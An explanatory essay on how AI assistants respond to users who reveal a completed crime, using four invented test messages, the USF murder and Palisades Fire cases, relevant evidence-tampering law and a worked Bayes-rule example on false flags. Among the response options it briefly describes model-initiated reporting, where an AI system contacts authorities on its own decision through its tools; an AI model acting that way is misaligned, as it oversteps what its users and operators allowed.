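# How AI assistants should respond when a user reveals a crime already committed

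## What an aftermath request is

An aftermath request is a first-person message to an AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that suggests the user has already committed an offence and wants help with what follows. Many people now go to these assistants first for legal, medical and personal advice, and some of those people have committed crimes. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a student in Missouri who later pleaded guilty to damaging cars in a campus car park. On the night of the damage, he asked ChatGPT, "Is there any way they could know it was me".

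The definition depends on what a message suggests, so it covers users who never name a crime and reveal it only through the tense or detail of a question. It also covers some users who have done nothing wrong, because a message can suggest an offence that never happened. The message must suggest a completed offence, meaning a crime whose elements have all already happened. A user who is holding someone captive has committed a crime, but it is still going on, and stopping it comes before any question about its aftermath.

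Aftermath requests differ a good deal among themselves. Four invented examples, the four test messages, give an idea of the range:

1. "I've scrubbed the whole room. Did I miss anything?"
2. "I threw the phone in the river. Can they still trace it to me?"
3. "I hit a man with my car an hour ago and drove home. What do I do?"
4. "I stole from my employer ten years ago. Should I tell anyone?"

The user who scrubbed the room mentions no crime, victim or pursuer, and a tenant hoping to get a deposit back could send the same words. Throwing a phone in a river is odder, and "they" implies that somebody is looking, but a woman hiding from a violent partner could also write that. The driver and the thief both state outright what they did. The driver's case is urgent because a man may be dying in the road, while the thief's is ten years old and can wait. The thief also wants to know about owning up,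 unlike the user with the phone, who wants to stay hidden.

### Planning, other people's crimes and general questions

With small changes, the driver's message would become a request for help planning a crime, such as "I want to run my neighbour over and make it look like an accident". Nobody has been hurt yet, and a useful answer could contribute to the injury. Providers have fairly clear rules for this case. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains its models to refuse requests for "instructions, tactics, or planning that could meaningfully enable violence".

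Questions about hiding a crime also count as planning if the user asks them before the crime. Levenson reports in *How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations* that Florida prosecutors allege a man accused of two murders asked ChatGPT about a human in a dumpster days before the victims went missing. If they are right, his question was part of the planning, even though it was about disposing of a body.

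A user may also ask about someone else's crime: "My brother hit a man with his car last night. Do I have to tell the police?" The user may be a witness and may get into trouble by helping the brother, but the brother has the most to lose and isn't part of the conversation. Some users who ask this have surely invented the brother, and an assistant usually can't tell which ones.

"What is the penalty for leaving the scene of an accident?" is a general question about law. A law student or crime novelist might ask it, and so might a driver who fled an accident and got home ten minutes ago. OpenAI aims to allow neutral questions about violence when people have factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, while leaving out operational detail. Earlier messages sometimes show why the user is asking, and OpenAI acknowledges that a message can look harmless alone while a longer pattern suggests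 something more worrying. But the reason can remain unclear even with more context. In the murder trials of Karen Read, as Levenson recounts, lawyers with months to prepare still disagreed about what a witness had meant by a Google search on how long it takes to die in the cold.

### Who can act on the message

The model is the software that writes the reply. It responds within seconds, and in an ordinary chat it has only the conversation to go on. It cannot look round the scrubbed room or check whether an ambulance has reached the man in the road. The company that trains it shapes how it will tend to reply, and some companies publish their aims. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In most chats, the model can affect events only through what it writes. If someone connects it to tools such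 as email, it could also contact an outsider.

The provider is the company that runs the assistant, stores its conversations and can contact the authorities. It works more slowly than the model and has more information, including account details and the user's other conversations. At OpenAI, automated systems look for signs of policy violations, and trained staff read each flagged conversation in context. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or send the case for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In 2026 it notified them about a Florida man who, according to a police affidavit cited by Waldvogel and De Vynck, had repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to murder his ex-girlfriend.

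Anthropic, whose test is somewhat different, will disclose limited information if it believes in good faith that doing so is necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property, according to The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*. Both companies' tests concern harm that someone can still prevent, so they fit a user who is planning a murder much better than one who admits to a theft from ten years ago.

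Providers also decide how long to keep conversations. OpenAI keeps chats on personal accounts until the user deletes them, and both companies say they remove deleted chats within 30 days in most cases. According to The Washington Post, OpenAI may keep deleted material longer if it has banned the account or if the law requires it.

Police normally see a conversation only after it has happened, and one way they obtain it is through legal process. OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives a US agency the content of chats, but a subpoena or court order is enough for account data such as a name or email address. An agency can ask the company to preserve data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while it obtains the required legal documents. OpenAI may also disclose data without a warrant if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury. It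 normally notifies the user before disclosing data, unless the law forbids notice or notice would be dangerous or counterproductive. Police can also obtain messages with the account holder's consent. ABA Journal's *Can generative AI prompts be used for evidence?* quotes an expert who says investigators need either that consent or a warrant to get messages from OpenAI.

Police often don't need to ask the company for a user's chats, because the same chats are on the user's phone. Michael Price, a litigation director at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that when officers ask to look through a phone, "most people consent". The Missouri student agreed to such a search. Anthropic asks agencies to send their requests to the customer where possible.

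Whatever a user types in reply to the model goes into a record that the provider stores and the police may one day read. Asking the user who scrubbed the room "What happened in there?" would be natural and might clear up an innocent misunderstanding, but if there was a crime, it would prompt the user to write out a confession.

### From search histories to chat logs

Prosecutors were using people's typed questions against them well before chatbots became popular. The jury that convicted Brian Walshe in 2025 of murdering his wife had seen his Google searches about disposing of a body. Legal experts told Levenson that the law treats chat logs much the same way, as electronic evidence of what a person did, wanted and was thinking.

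A chat log usually reveals more than a search history. A search is a few words without explanation, while a person talking to a chatbot tends to give background, react to the answer and ask again. Users also often assume that nobody else will look, so they ask very direct questions, which helps explain why investigators like these logs. But Price's remark that with such logs "there's no guessing at what your thought process is" seems too strong, since anyone reading the message about the scrubbed room would be guessing about nearly everything.

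It is hard to establish how often this happens. Waldvogel and De Vynck reviewed public records and local news and found chatbot logs in 12 court cases over two years, some of which were civil suits that involved no crime. But police and civil litigants don't have to present everything they collect, so the number of investigations involving chat logs is probably much higher.

Government requests to OpenAI for chat content have risen steeply from a low base. OpenAI received 13 in the second half of 2024 and 75 in the second half of 2025, and it disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75. The latest count, in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, is 146 for the first half of 2026, about eleven times the 2024 figure. Requests for account data alone grew at almost the same rate, from 57 to 620. Growth in the number of users probably explains part of this. The figures cover every sort of investigation,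 including many unrelated to an aftermath request, and they exclude phones that officers searched directly. Anthropic received far fewer requests for content, with two in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts.

A log also doesn't guarantee a conviction. Prosecutors in the Palisades Fire arson case relied partly on the defendant's ChatGPT use, and the first jury split 10–2 for acquittal. Daily Journal's *Hung jury exposes challenges in Palisades fire prosecution* (2026) reported that some lawyers and academics doubted whether the AI evidence had impressed the jurors. A second jury convicted him in November 2026 (Paoletto, *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire*, 2026).

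US lawyers have begun telling clients not to treat chatbots as confidants, according to a Reuters report in beSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026). The main reason is that these conversations generally lack legal privilege, the rule that keeps confidential talks between client and lawyer out of evidence. However, two federal courts reached opposite results on AI materials in February 2026 (National Association of Attorneys General, 2026).

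### Why a past crime is a different problem

Refusing to help a user plan a crime may prevent it. In an aftermath request, the crime has already happened, and no reply can undo a collision or a theft from an employer ten years ago. An assistant might still have good grounds to refuse, but "this could enable harm" is no longer enough by itself. Anyone justifying the refusal has to specify what the harm would be and who would suffer it.

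After a crime, evidence may survive or disappear, which affects a court's chance of reaching the right result. That matters to victims and to any innocent person the police suspect. Victims may also need treatment, repayment, or information about what happened to a relative.

The user also has rights at stake, and more immediately than someone who has only asked about a crime. Anyone the police may soon question, guilty or not, has an interest in staying silent and getting advice first. A careless answer can damage that interest. If the assistant urges the thief to write to the old employer tonight, the thief may sign a confession before learning what the consequences could be.

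A past act can also cause continuing harm, which is injury or danger that can still be reduced. An untreated wound is the clearest example. The man the driver hit may be alive, and if he is, getting him help matters more than anything else the assistant could do in that conversation. A user's account of hurting someone may also be a sign that they will do it again.

The importance of each of these depends on the message. If the phone in the river is evidence of a crime, an answer about tracing it mainly affects whether investigators find the owner, and it seems to help only the owner. In the driver's case, a life may depend on the next few minutes. The thief's question involves no visible emergency, and an honest answer might lead to repayment.

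There are four main ways to respond:

- **Refusing** means declining to give concealment help, which is advice or action that makes evidence harder to find, or a false account easier to believe.
- **Lawyer redirection** means telling the user to speak to a defence lawyer, and why, in place of giving tactical advice.
- **Harm reduction** is help aimed at lessening injury from conduct that has happened or will happen anyway, without approving of it.
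- **Reporting** means passing the matter to the authorities, either by provider reporting, where the company's staff decide to hand over a conversation without an order to do so, or by model-initiated reporting, where an AI system contacts the authorities or another outsider on its own decision, using tools it has access to.

An assistant can combine several of these in one reply. It could tell the driver to call an ambulance immediately, suggest a lawyer for the later conversation with the police, and decline to help with the dent in the car. The scrubbed room raises a more basic problem because the assistant does not yet know whether there was a crime.

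## Reading a message for signs of a past crime

Six features can make a message look like an aftermath request: past tense, first person, physical detail, urgency, a question about being traced, and a denial of something nobody has alleged. "I've scrubbed the whole room. Did I miss anything?" has two of them, or three if scrubbing counts as physical detail. All six also appear in messages from people who have committed no crime, so an assistant needs some idea of how strongly each one suggests a crime.

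### Six signals and their innocent readings

Past tense helps separate an account of a past act, such as "I hit a man with my car", from a plan, such as "I want to run my neighbour over", but it doesn't establish that the user committed a crime. Novelists write mostly in the past tense, and a user who pastes in a page of a thriller may not say that it is fiction. A true account may also describe something lawful. "I stabbed him and he stopped moving" could come from a person who has just fought off an attacker, and self-defence can be a complete defence to a murder charge.

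Writing "I" suggests that the user committed the act, though a novel's narrator can say "I" too. Users who sincerely but wrongly believe they are guilty are harder to handle. A driver who felt a bump in the dark may be sure they hit someone when the car only hit a pothole. A nurse whose patient has died may write "I killed her" after making no mistake. A user with something to hide can avoid "I" by asking what happens if "someone" does it, or if "you" do.

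A user who writes "There's blood all over the bathroom and I've used every towel" probably has first-hand knowledge of the scene, but could be a victim or witness. They may have been the one bleeding, or may have come home and found a relative dead. Physical detail is also weaker evidence against fiction than it may seem, because thriller writers work hard to get it right.

Urgency is a stronger sign that the event is real, because few novelists need an answer within minutes. The words "an hour ago" in the driver's message are decent evidence that something really happened, but much weaker evidence of a crime, since people panic just as badly after an accident that was nobody's fault.

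A question about being traced implies that somebody is looking for the user, though not necessarily the police. A woman hiding from a violent partner or a journalist's confidential source might ask whether a discarded phone can be traced. Some innocent people also fear the police, particularly if they were near the scene and expect to be blamed.

A user who opens with a denial may be answering an accusation that the assistant hasn't seen. "I never touched her, so how do I explain the bruises?" can seem suspicious because the assistant hasn't accused the user of anything, but someone else may have done so shortly before. A person facing a false accusation has good reason to start by denying it.

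Jokes can contain some of these signals too. "I've murdered an entire cheesecake and need to hide the evidence" is in the first person and the past tense and mentions concealment, but nobody would worry about it. Deadpan confessions are harder to recognize as jokes. Some users will type one just to see what the assistant does, and they can imitate all six signals at once.

### Tense and timing in the South Florida case

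Tense can mislead even when nobody is joking or making things up. In a Florida double murder case, for example, prosecutors cite an exchange with ChatGPT about disposing of a person. According to an affidavit quoted by Levenson, the user asked what happens if a human "has a put" (presumably "has been put") in a black garbage bag and thrown in a dumpster. ChatGPT answered that it sounded dangerous, and the user asked, "How would they find out." Prosecutors say Hisham Abugharbieh sent the messages on 13 April 2026.

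Zamil Limon, who was Abugharbieh's roommate, and Nahida Bristy were doctoral students at the University of South Florida. They disappeared on 16 April, according to AP's *Prosecutors seek death penalty for man accused of killing 2 USF students* (2026), and FOX 13's *Suspect in USF students' murders indicted by grand jury* dates the missing-person report to the following day. If the dates are right, a question that seems to describe a body already in a bag came three days before either student disappeared.

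Grammar explains part of this. In a clause that begins with "if", "has been put" means that the bagging comes before whatever happens next, not necessarily before the user typed the message. A hurried reader, or software that looks for past events, could still take the question as a report of something done.

The affidavit also contains the opposite case, a question that sounds like planning but came after the alleged murders. On 19 April, three days after the students disappeared, Abugharbieh allegedly asked, "Will my neighbors hear my gun". The question doesn't fit the alleged weapon, because the Hillsborough State Attorney's Office's *State Attorney's Office Seeking Death Penalty* (2026) accuses him of stabbing both students. It may have concerned something that had not happened yet. Anyone sorting the messages by tense alone would read the dumpster question as coming after the murders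 and the gun question as planning for them, and on the prosecution's account both readings would be wrong.

According to the affidavit, he asked on 23 April what "missing endangered adult" means. Prosecutors may well treat the question as evidence that he was following the search for his own victims. But anyone might ask it after seeing a missing roommate described that way.

The first of these mistakes is the more dangerous one for an assistant to make. If it treats the dumpster question as about a past crime, it may decline to help with concealment, suggest a lawyer and do nothing more while two people are still alive. The timing was unclear, so a sensible reply would have allowed for both possibilities.

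The 13 April question looks so bad now mostly because of evidence from outside the chat. Tangermann reports in *Double Murder Suspect Asked ChatGPT How to Hide Body in Dumpster* that another roommate saw Abugharbieh loading boxes into a compactor dumpster, and that a search then turned up Limon's student ID. Investigators later found Limon's body in a rubbish bag beside a bridge. None of this evidence existed on 13 April, and a fan of true-crime podcasts could have typed the same words.

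No court has yet tested the evidence. Abugharbieh pleaded not guilty in May 2026. WUWF's *Roommate accused in killing of two USF doctoral students pleads not guilty* (2026) gives 3 November 2027 as the start of his trial. He faces seven charges, including two of first-degree murder and one of tampering with physical evidence. Prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty. The next status hearing is on 10 December, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Suspect's defense pleads not guilty in double murder of USF students case*.

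### A question about fault in the Palisades fire case

The Palisades fire case has a verdict, but the meaning of its best-known ChatGPT message is still in dispute. Sensors detected a small brush fire above Los Angeles at 12:12 a.m. on 1 January 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Man Arrested on Federal Criminal Complaint*. Phone data showed that Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver, was 30 feet from the fire as it grew. He tried several times to call 911 and got through when he reached the bottom of the trail. The same night he asked ChatGPT whether "you" are at fault if your cigarettes start a fire. It answered "yes" and explained why, according to an agent's affidavit cited by Paoletto. Firefighters put out the visible flames, but the fire smouldered underground for nearly a week and then became the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people.

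The question is in the present tense, is addressed to "you" and admits nothing. Several of the six signals are missing. It became evidence because of when and where he typed it, which the police learned from his phone.

At the first trial, the two sides gave opposite accounts of Rinderknecht's question to ChatGPT. He had made a screen recording that showed his phone dialling 911 and then the question. Prosecutors argued that he was creating an innocent explanation for the fire and a record of himself trying to help, as Hannah, Watt and Andone report in *The Palisades Fire arson trial ended in a jury deadlock and mistrial*. The defence said he was behaving like a concerned citizen. The recording slightly favours the prosecution, since few people record themselves asking a chatbot a question. But someone who happened to be beside a new fire might also want proof of having reported it.

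A third possibility is that he asked the question sincerely, because he thought one of his cigarettes had started the fire. Investigators had ruled out cigarettes, and prosecutors argued that he used a lighter. But at the retrial, according to his lawyer, Steven Haney, prosecutors suggested a cigarette as a possible cause, which Haney told reporters showed their uncertainty. If Haney described the change correctly, prosecutors first treated the question as a staged alibi, then still counted it towards guilt at the retrial, when their own theory allowed that it was sincere.

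Rinderknecht's later behaviour raised the same difficulty. An agent testified that Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT about deleting stored messages shortly after officers served a search warrant, according to MCAC's *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use* (2026). The timing looks suspicious, but he might also have wanted to hide other things. Claims Journal's *10 Jurors Said Palisades Fire Suspect Isn’t Guilty* (2026) reports that jurors heard he had sent a woman angry and vile messages after she rejected him.

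The jurors saw only a selection of the messages. Prosecutors drew on more than 8,000 of the defendant's interactions with ChatGPT, according to California Insider's *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind*. If one in a thousand messages from an innocent user would sound sinister when read aloud in court, a user with 8,000 messages would have about eight of them, enough for a prosecutor to quote in an opening statement. One of the ten jurors who voted to acquit at the first trial said that the defendant was "just being human" and that she frequently talks to ChatGPT too.

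On 20 November 2026, the second jury found Rinderknecht guilty on two counts: destruction of property by fire and arson affecting property used in interstate commerce. He faces between five and 40 years in prison, and the judge is due to sentence him on 17 March. The verdict doesn't reveal how the jurors read the ChatGPT question. Eastman's legal blog post, *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (2026), reports that they cited his own testimony as key evidence. The charges had also changed. *Jury Deliberations Underway in Second Palisades Arson Trial* (2026) explains that prosecutors dropped a third count and limited the first to the original brush fire, so the second jury could convict on that count without holding him responsible for the disaster a week later.

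Two juries, several expert witnesses and a large team of investigators had his location, his 911 calls and an eight-hour interview to help them interpret one sentence, but a model in an ordinary chat has only what the user has typed.

### How often a flagged message is genuine

Court cases are a misleading guide to how reliable these signals are. Nearly every suspicious message that reaches a courtroom was written by someone the police already had other reasons to investigate, so the cases give some idea of what guilty people type but almost no idea of how many innocent people type the same things. Without knowing that, nobody can work out how strongly a suspicious message suggests guilt.

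Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine the two numbers. It gives the probability that a crime took place, given that a detector has flagged the message:

P(crime | flag) = P(flag | crime) × P(crime) ÷ P(flag)

Here P(flag) covers every flag, true and false. The detector could be a model, a separate piece of software or a human reader. The three figures below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the arithmetic, and nobody measured them:

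- One in 1,000 messages of the "scrubbed room" kind follows a serious crime.
- The detector flags 90% of the messages that do.
- It wrongly flags 2% of the messages that don't.

Among 100,000 such messages, 100 have a serious crime behind them, and the detector flags 90 of those. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 innocent messages, or 1,998. Of the 2,088 flagged messages, only 90, or about 4.3%, involve a serious crime.

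Most people expect a far higher figure from a detector that is right so often. The trouble is that innocent messages outnumber the others by 999 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces a great many flags. Changing one assumption at a time gives a sense of which ones matter:

| Change to the assumptions | True flags per 100,000 | False flags per 100,000 | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
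| None | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| The detector catches every crime | 100 | 1,998 | 4.8% |
| It wrongly flags 0.2% instead of 2% | 90 | about 200 | 31% |
| One message in 100 follows a serious crime | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| One message in 10,000 does | 9 | about 2,000 | 0.4% |

Making the detector more sensitive barely helps, but reducing its false alarms helps a great deal. So does checking only the kinds of messages where crime is more common. The driver's message, "I hit a man with my car an hour ago", is probably one of these, because people have fewer innocent reasons to write that than to write about a clean room.

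A single added detail can also change the probability greatly. Suppose the user who scrubbed the room adds that the police have been asking about a missing flatmate. Assume that half of the genuine flagged messages contain a detail like this, and only 2.5% of the false ones do. That leaves 45 genuine messages and about 50 false ones, so the probability of a serious crime rises from 4.3% to about 47%.

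If the user instead mentions a landlord's inspection tomorrow, the probability falls. This example assumes that 40% of the innocent flagged users would mention one, as would 5% of the guilty, either because they are lying or because they happen to be moving out. That leaves about 799 messages from innocent users and four or five from guilty ones, so the probability is around 0.6%.

In both cases, the weight of a detail depends on how much more common it is in one group than in the other. Under these assumptions, the missing flatmate is 20 times as common among the genuine messages. A vivid description of a bloodstain might be equally common in both groups, since crime novelists often write them. If so, however alarming the description is, it wouldn't change how likely the message is to be genuine.

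Several details together are easy to overcount because they are rarely independent. If a second detail were also 20 times as common among genuine messages, and independent of the first, the probability would rise from 47% to about 95%. But a novelist who has invented a missing flatmate will probably also invent the detective, the bloodstain and the phone in the river. Among messages that mention the flatmate, the second detail may therefore be no more common in genuine ones than in fiction, which would leave the probability at 47%. A detector that adds a point for every signal would give its highest scores to detailed crime fiction.

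A researcher who wanted to replace the assumed 90% and 2% with measurements would need a set of messages that followed real crimes and a large set of similar messages that didn't. Court records could supply some of the first set, but they overrepresent murders and people who were caught. The second set would be harder to build because the researcher would have to establish that no crime lay behind thousands of strange questions. Tests on invented messages would be little help in estimating either figure unless those messages resembled what people really type.

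How high the probability needs to be depends on what the assistant would do. At 4.3%, telling a user "if anyone is hurt, call an ambulance now" is clearly worthwhile, because the innocent majority lose only a few seconds reading it. Accusing users of murder at 4.3% would insult 22 innocent people for every guilty one, and reporting them would do those 22 people much more harm.

### When to ask a clarifying question

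An assistant that is unsure whether a message refers to a past crime can ask, as it would in most conversations, but the user's answer will be kept in a stored record. The assistant should therefore ask only if the question is useful enough to justify the risk to the user.

It seems reasonable for the assistant to ask only questions whose answers would affect what it does next and which the user can answer without describing the act. "Is anyone hurt or in danger right now?" meets both conditions, because a yes changes the whole conversation without committing the user to any account of how the danger arose. It also suits messages whose timing is unclear, like the one about the dumpster, because it covers both someone already injured and someone about to be injured.

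The assistant should tell the driver to call an ambulance before it asks anything. Then it can ask whether help is on the way and whether the driver knows exactly where the man is, since the crew will need the location. It shouldn't ask "How fast were you going?" or "Had you been drinking?", because the answers would matter a great deal to a prosecutor but wouldn't get the ambulance there any sooner.

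Asking users about their purpose is less useful than it seems, because a guilty user can lie. Suppose the assistant asks the user who scrubbed the room, "Are you moving out?" Assume that 90% of innocent flagged users would say yes, and that 60% of guilty ones would too, some of them because the question suggested an excuse. A yes then lowers the probability of a serious crime only from 4.3% to about 2.9%, which is too small a drop to justify relaxing completely.

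Sometimes the assistant can respond usefully without asking the user to explain. It could tell the user with the phone that a domestic violence service can help them plan for their safety if someone violent is looking for them, and that the assistant won't help anyone keep evidence from the police. This would give a woman in hiding something she can use without making her explain herself first, and it wouldn't teach someone hiding a crime anything about tracing phones. ChatGPT could have answered Rinderknecht's question in a similar way, by explaining that whether someone is at fault for an accidental fire depends largely on how careless they were and on local law, without asking whether he had dropped a cigarette.

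When a user has already admitted to a theft, the assistant doesn't need to ask whether a crime occurred. It is worth asking which country or state the theft happened in, because the time limits for prosecution and civil claims vary from place to place. Asking how much the user took and how they did it would add the two facts most useful to a prosecutor, and the assistant needs neither to explain why the user should get legal advice before telling anyone else.

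## When help after a crime becomes a new offence

If the user who stole from an employer ten years ago shreds the old accounts tonight to mislead investigators, that is probably a new crime. Destroying evidence and misleading the police are usually separate offences, which prosecutors can charge alongside the original crime. When police arrested Hisham Abugharbieh over the deaths of the two South Florida students, the charges included murder and unlawfully holding or moving a dead body, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida adds ChatGPT to USF murder investigation* (2026). The second charge concerns only what he allegedly did with a body, so a jury could in principle convict him of it and acquit him of murder.

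A request for help after a crime can therefore also be a request for help with a future one. If the scrubbed room is a crime scene, the user has probably destroyed evidence already, and by asking "Did I miss anything?" is seeking help to destroy the rest. The usual reason for refusing to help someone plan a crime then applies to the cover-up.

### The main offences

Under US federal law, an accessory after the fact is someone who knows that another person has committed a federal offence and helps that person in order to hinder their arrest, trial or punishment. This definition, set out in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Accessory after the fact* (2023), requires both knowledge and purpose. A doctor who treats a bank robber's gunshot wound may know about the robbery, but is acting to treat the injury rather than to help the robber avoid prison.

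US federal law punishes help before a crime much more severely than help afterwards. Anyone who aids or counsels a federal offence is punishable as if they had committed it, under a provision listed in UNODC's *Database of Legislation*. Someone who helps only afterwards faces at most half the offender's maximum sentence, or 15 years if the offender could get life imprisonment or death, according to the text published by the U.S. Government Publishing Office (2011).

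Federal prosecutors seldom use the accessory law. TRAC, which compiles government enforcement records, counted 18 prosecutions and 14 convictions under it in the 2026 fiscal year up to March. This is probably partly because most murders, thefts and assaults are state crimes, which the law doesn't cover. It also can't be used against the offender, since nobody can be an accessory to their own crime. Laws against tampering with evidence can apply to the offender, so they matter more for someone asking about their own past act.

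| Offence | Who can commit it | Conduct | Knowledge and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessory after the fact (18 U.S.C. 3) | Anyone but the offender | Helping the offender | Knows of the federal offence and aims to hinder arrest, trial or punishment |
| Evidence tampering (18 U.S.C. 1512(c)(1)) | Anyone | Altering, destroying or hiding a record or object, or trying to | Acts corruptly, intending to make it less usable or available in a federal proceeding |
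| Destroying or falsifying records (18 U.S.C. 1519) | Anyone | Altering, destroying, hiding or falsifying a record or tangible object | Acts knowingly, intending to obstruct or influence a federal matter, including one that has not begun |
| Tampering with evidence (Florida Statutes 918.13) | Anyone | Altering, destroying, hiding or removing an item, or using false evidence | Knows that an investigation or proceeding has begun or is about to, and aims to impair the evidence or mislead officials |
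| Assisting an offender (Criminal Law Act 1967, section 4, England and Wales) | Anyone but the offender | Any act without lawful authority or reasonable excuse | Knows or believes the person is guilty and intends to impede arrest or prosecution |
| Perverting the course of justice (English common law) | Anyone | An act that tends to pervert the course of justice | Intends to pervert it |

These laws differ on how early they apply. In Florida, a defence lawyer could argue that someone who cleaned up before anybody was missing did not know that an investigation was about to start. English law is stricter, as the Court of Appeal held in *R v Rafique* (1993) that disposing of evidence can pervert the course of justice even before the police begin investigating.

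The laws also differ on what counts as evidence. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court overturned a fishing captain's conviction under section 1519 for having undersized fish thrown overboard. It held that a "tangible object" in that law must be something people use to record or preserve information. That definition would cover a phone thrown into a river but not a bloodstained towel, which could still come under Florida's law.

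A person can be guilty of tampering with evidence without being guilty of anything else. Someone who killed an attacker in lawful self-defence could still be guilty of tampering for hiding the knife. Advice on cleaning up may be the most damaging thing an assistant could offer an innocent user who has panicked. It could also lead them to destroy evidence that supports their account, such as the attacker's fingerprints on the knife.

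Simply keeping quiet is generally not enough for any of these offences, although some separate laws require people to report certain crimes.

### What the four users are asking for

The user who scrubbed the room comes closest to asking for help with a new offence. In England, a human friend who knew about a crime in the room, wanted the user to get away with it and pointed out a missed stain could be guilty of assisting an offender. The same advice would be lawful if the user were a tenant trying to get a deposit back. Guilt depends on what the friend knows and wants, and an assistant that has read only two short sentences knows very little about the situation.

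The second user may already have committed an offence by throwing the phone in the river. The question "Can they still trace it to me?" may only be a request for information, since learning that a phone is traceable doesn't hide it. But a yes might prompt the user to destroy something else, and a no might encourage them to stick to a false story.

Prosecutors in the South Florida case cite a similar question. Axios' *Florida AG probes ChatGPT's role in USF student killings* (2026) reports that after the students disappeared, Abugharbieh allegedly asked ChatGPT whether Apple would know who an iPhone's new user was. He also asked whether his car's identification number could be changed, according to ABA Journal's *Suspect in students' killings asked ChatGPT how to dispose of bodies* (2026). Someone who had just bought a used phone might well ask the first question. The second is harder to explain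 innocently, but a factual answer such as "that is illegal" wouldn't help anyone conceal a crime.

The driver asks only "What do I do?", so the assistant has to choose what kind of help to give. Only some kinds, such as advice on repairing the dent before anyone sees it, would help conceal the crime. The driver may also still have legal duties. In England, a driver who did not give their details at the scene must report the accident to the police as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 24 hours at the latest. Advice to wait and see could therefore lead to a further offence.

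If a thief asks "Should I tell anyone?", an assistant can explain the risks of confessing. The thief isn't asking for help with hiding the crime or avoiding detection, and the explanation doesn't become such help if the thief then decides to say nothing. Writing a letter that blames a former colleague for the theft would be help with concealment.

### Explaining and acting

An agent, meaning an assistant connected to tools, can delete messages or wipe a device at the user's request, and could destroy the evidence within seconds. A user who only reads about deletion still has to do it themselves, and may change their mind first.

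Delegating an act to an AI agent doesn't make the user any less guilty. US federal law punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be an offence if they did it themselves, according to the provision in UNODC's database. A user who tells an agent to wipe a phone to defeat a federal investigation is therefore in much the same position as one who wipes it by hand. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, likewise concludes that an AI system's help leaves the user's liability essentially unchanged.

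An agent could also involve people who don't know they are helping with a crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers agents that hire human workers to carry out parts of a crime, and treats each worker's liability as depending on whether they knew of the crime or wilfully ignored it. If an agent booked a cleaner to scrub the room, an unsuspecting cleaner would presumably commit no offence, even if they destroyed all the evidence.

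Most requests to delete things are innocent, and an agent that refused to wipe a phone before its owner sold it would be irritating. But an agent often has more information than a chatbot, because it may be able to read the messages it is about to delete. Most users also lose little by waiting, since they can delete their photographs next week but may never be able to recover them once they are gone. If Jonathan Rinderknecht had put his question about deleting messages to an agent with access to his accounts, it could have deleted them during the Palisades fire investigation.

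Even when an assistant has no tools, its writing can count as acting rather than explaining. A backdated receipt is false evidence as soon as the assistant produces it, and the user only has to hand it over. The same is true of a witness statement invented for a friend to sign.

### Is concealment a new wrong?

That something is illegal doesn't prove that it is wrong. The moral argument against concealment help has three premises:

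- Victims and people whom the police wrongly suspect have a stake in the evidence.
- Concealment damages that evidence.
- Anyone who knowingly helps to damage it shares responsibility for the damage.

If all three are true, helping to conceal a crime wrongs somebody even though it cannot make the original crime worse. Suppose the driver gets the dent repaired. The repair may deprive the injured man of his best chance of proving who hit him and claiming the cost of his treatment, and it may make it harder for the owner of a similar car to convince the police that somebody else was responsible.

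When an offence is trivial, such as dropping litter, little may depend on the evidence, so the argument gives an assistant only a weak reason not to tell someone whether to worry about a camera. English law partly allows for this, since the offence of assisting an offender applies only if the original crime could bring an adult with no record at least five years in prison. Perverting the course of justice has no such threshold. In 2013 an English court jailed Chris Huhne, a former cabinet minister, and his ex-wife Vicky Pryce for eight months each because she had accepted penalty points for his speeding. A small offence can therefore lead to a serious one, which is another reason not to help even when the original offence is trivial.

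Unjust laws are a bigger problem for the argument. In a country that punishes consensual gay sex, a man who deletes messages from his partner is destroying evidence of a crime, but no victim needs that evidence, and keeping it could only hurt him and his partner. The argument gives no reason to condemn him or anyone who helps him, even though the help may be illegal there. Many people consider the law they broke unjust, including some tax evaders, so a better test than the user's opinion is whether anyone has suffered a loss that the evidence could help to prove or repair. Tax evasion meets that test because other taxpayers have to make up the lost revenue.

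Another objection is that the information is freely available. An OpenAI spokesperson made a similar point after a mass shooting at Florida State University, which the accused gunman had discussed with ChatGPT. The spokesperson said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available across public sources, according to Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026). If a quick search would give the user the same fact, the assistant's answer may do little extra damage to the evidence. This is a reasonable defence of explaining in general terms that phones leave records, but a poor one for answering "Did I miss anything?", because no public page covers what the user overlooked at the scene.

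In the United States, the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, but it doesn't allow them to destroy existing evidence. The thief may stay silent about the accounts but may not shred them, and the friend who shreds them can't rely on the thief's right to silence. The right does show that making a conviction less likely isn't wrong in itself. An assistant that explains the right to silence may make a conviction less likely without damaging any evidence, as does a defence lawyer who advises a client not to answer questions.

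The weakest part of the argument, when applied to an AI assistant, is the word "knowingly". Under the invented figures in the previous section, only 4.3% of flagged scrubbed-room messages follow a serious crime, so an assistant that answers one risks helping a criminal but doesn't do so knowingly. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on how much damage the answer could do and how much innocent users need it. The argument applies almost in full if the driver, who has admitted to hitting a man, asks for help hiding the dent.

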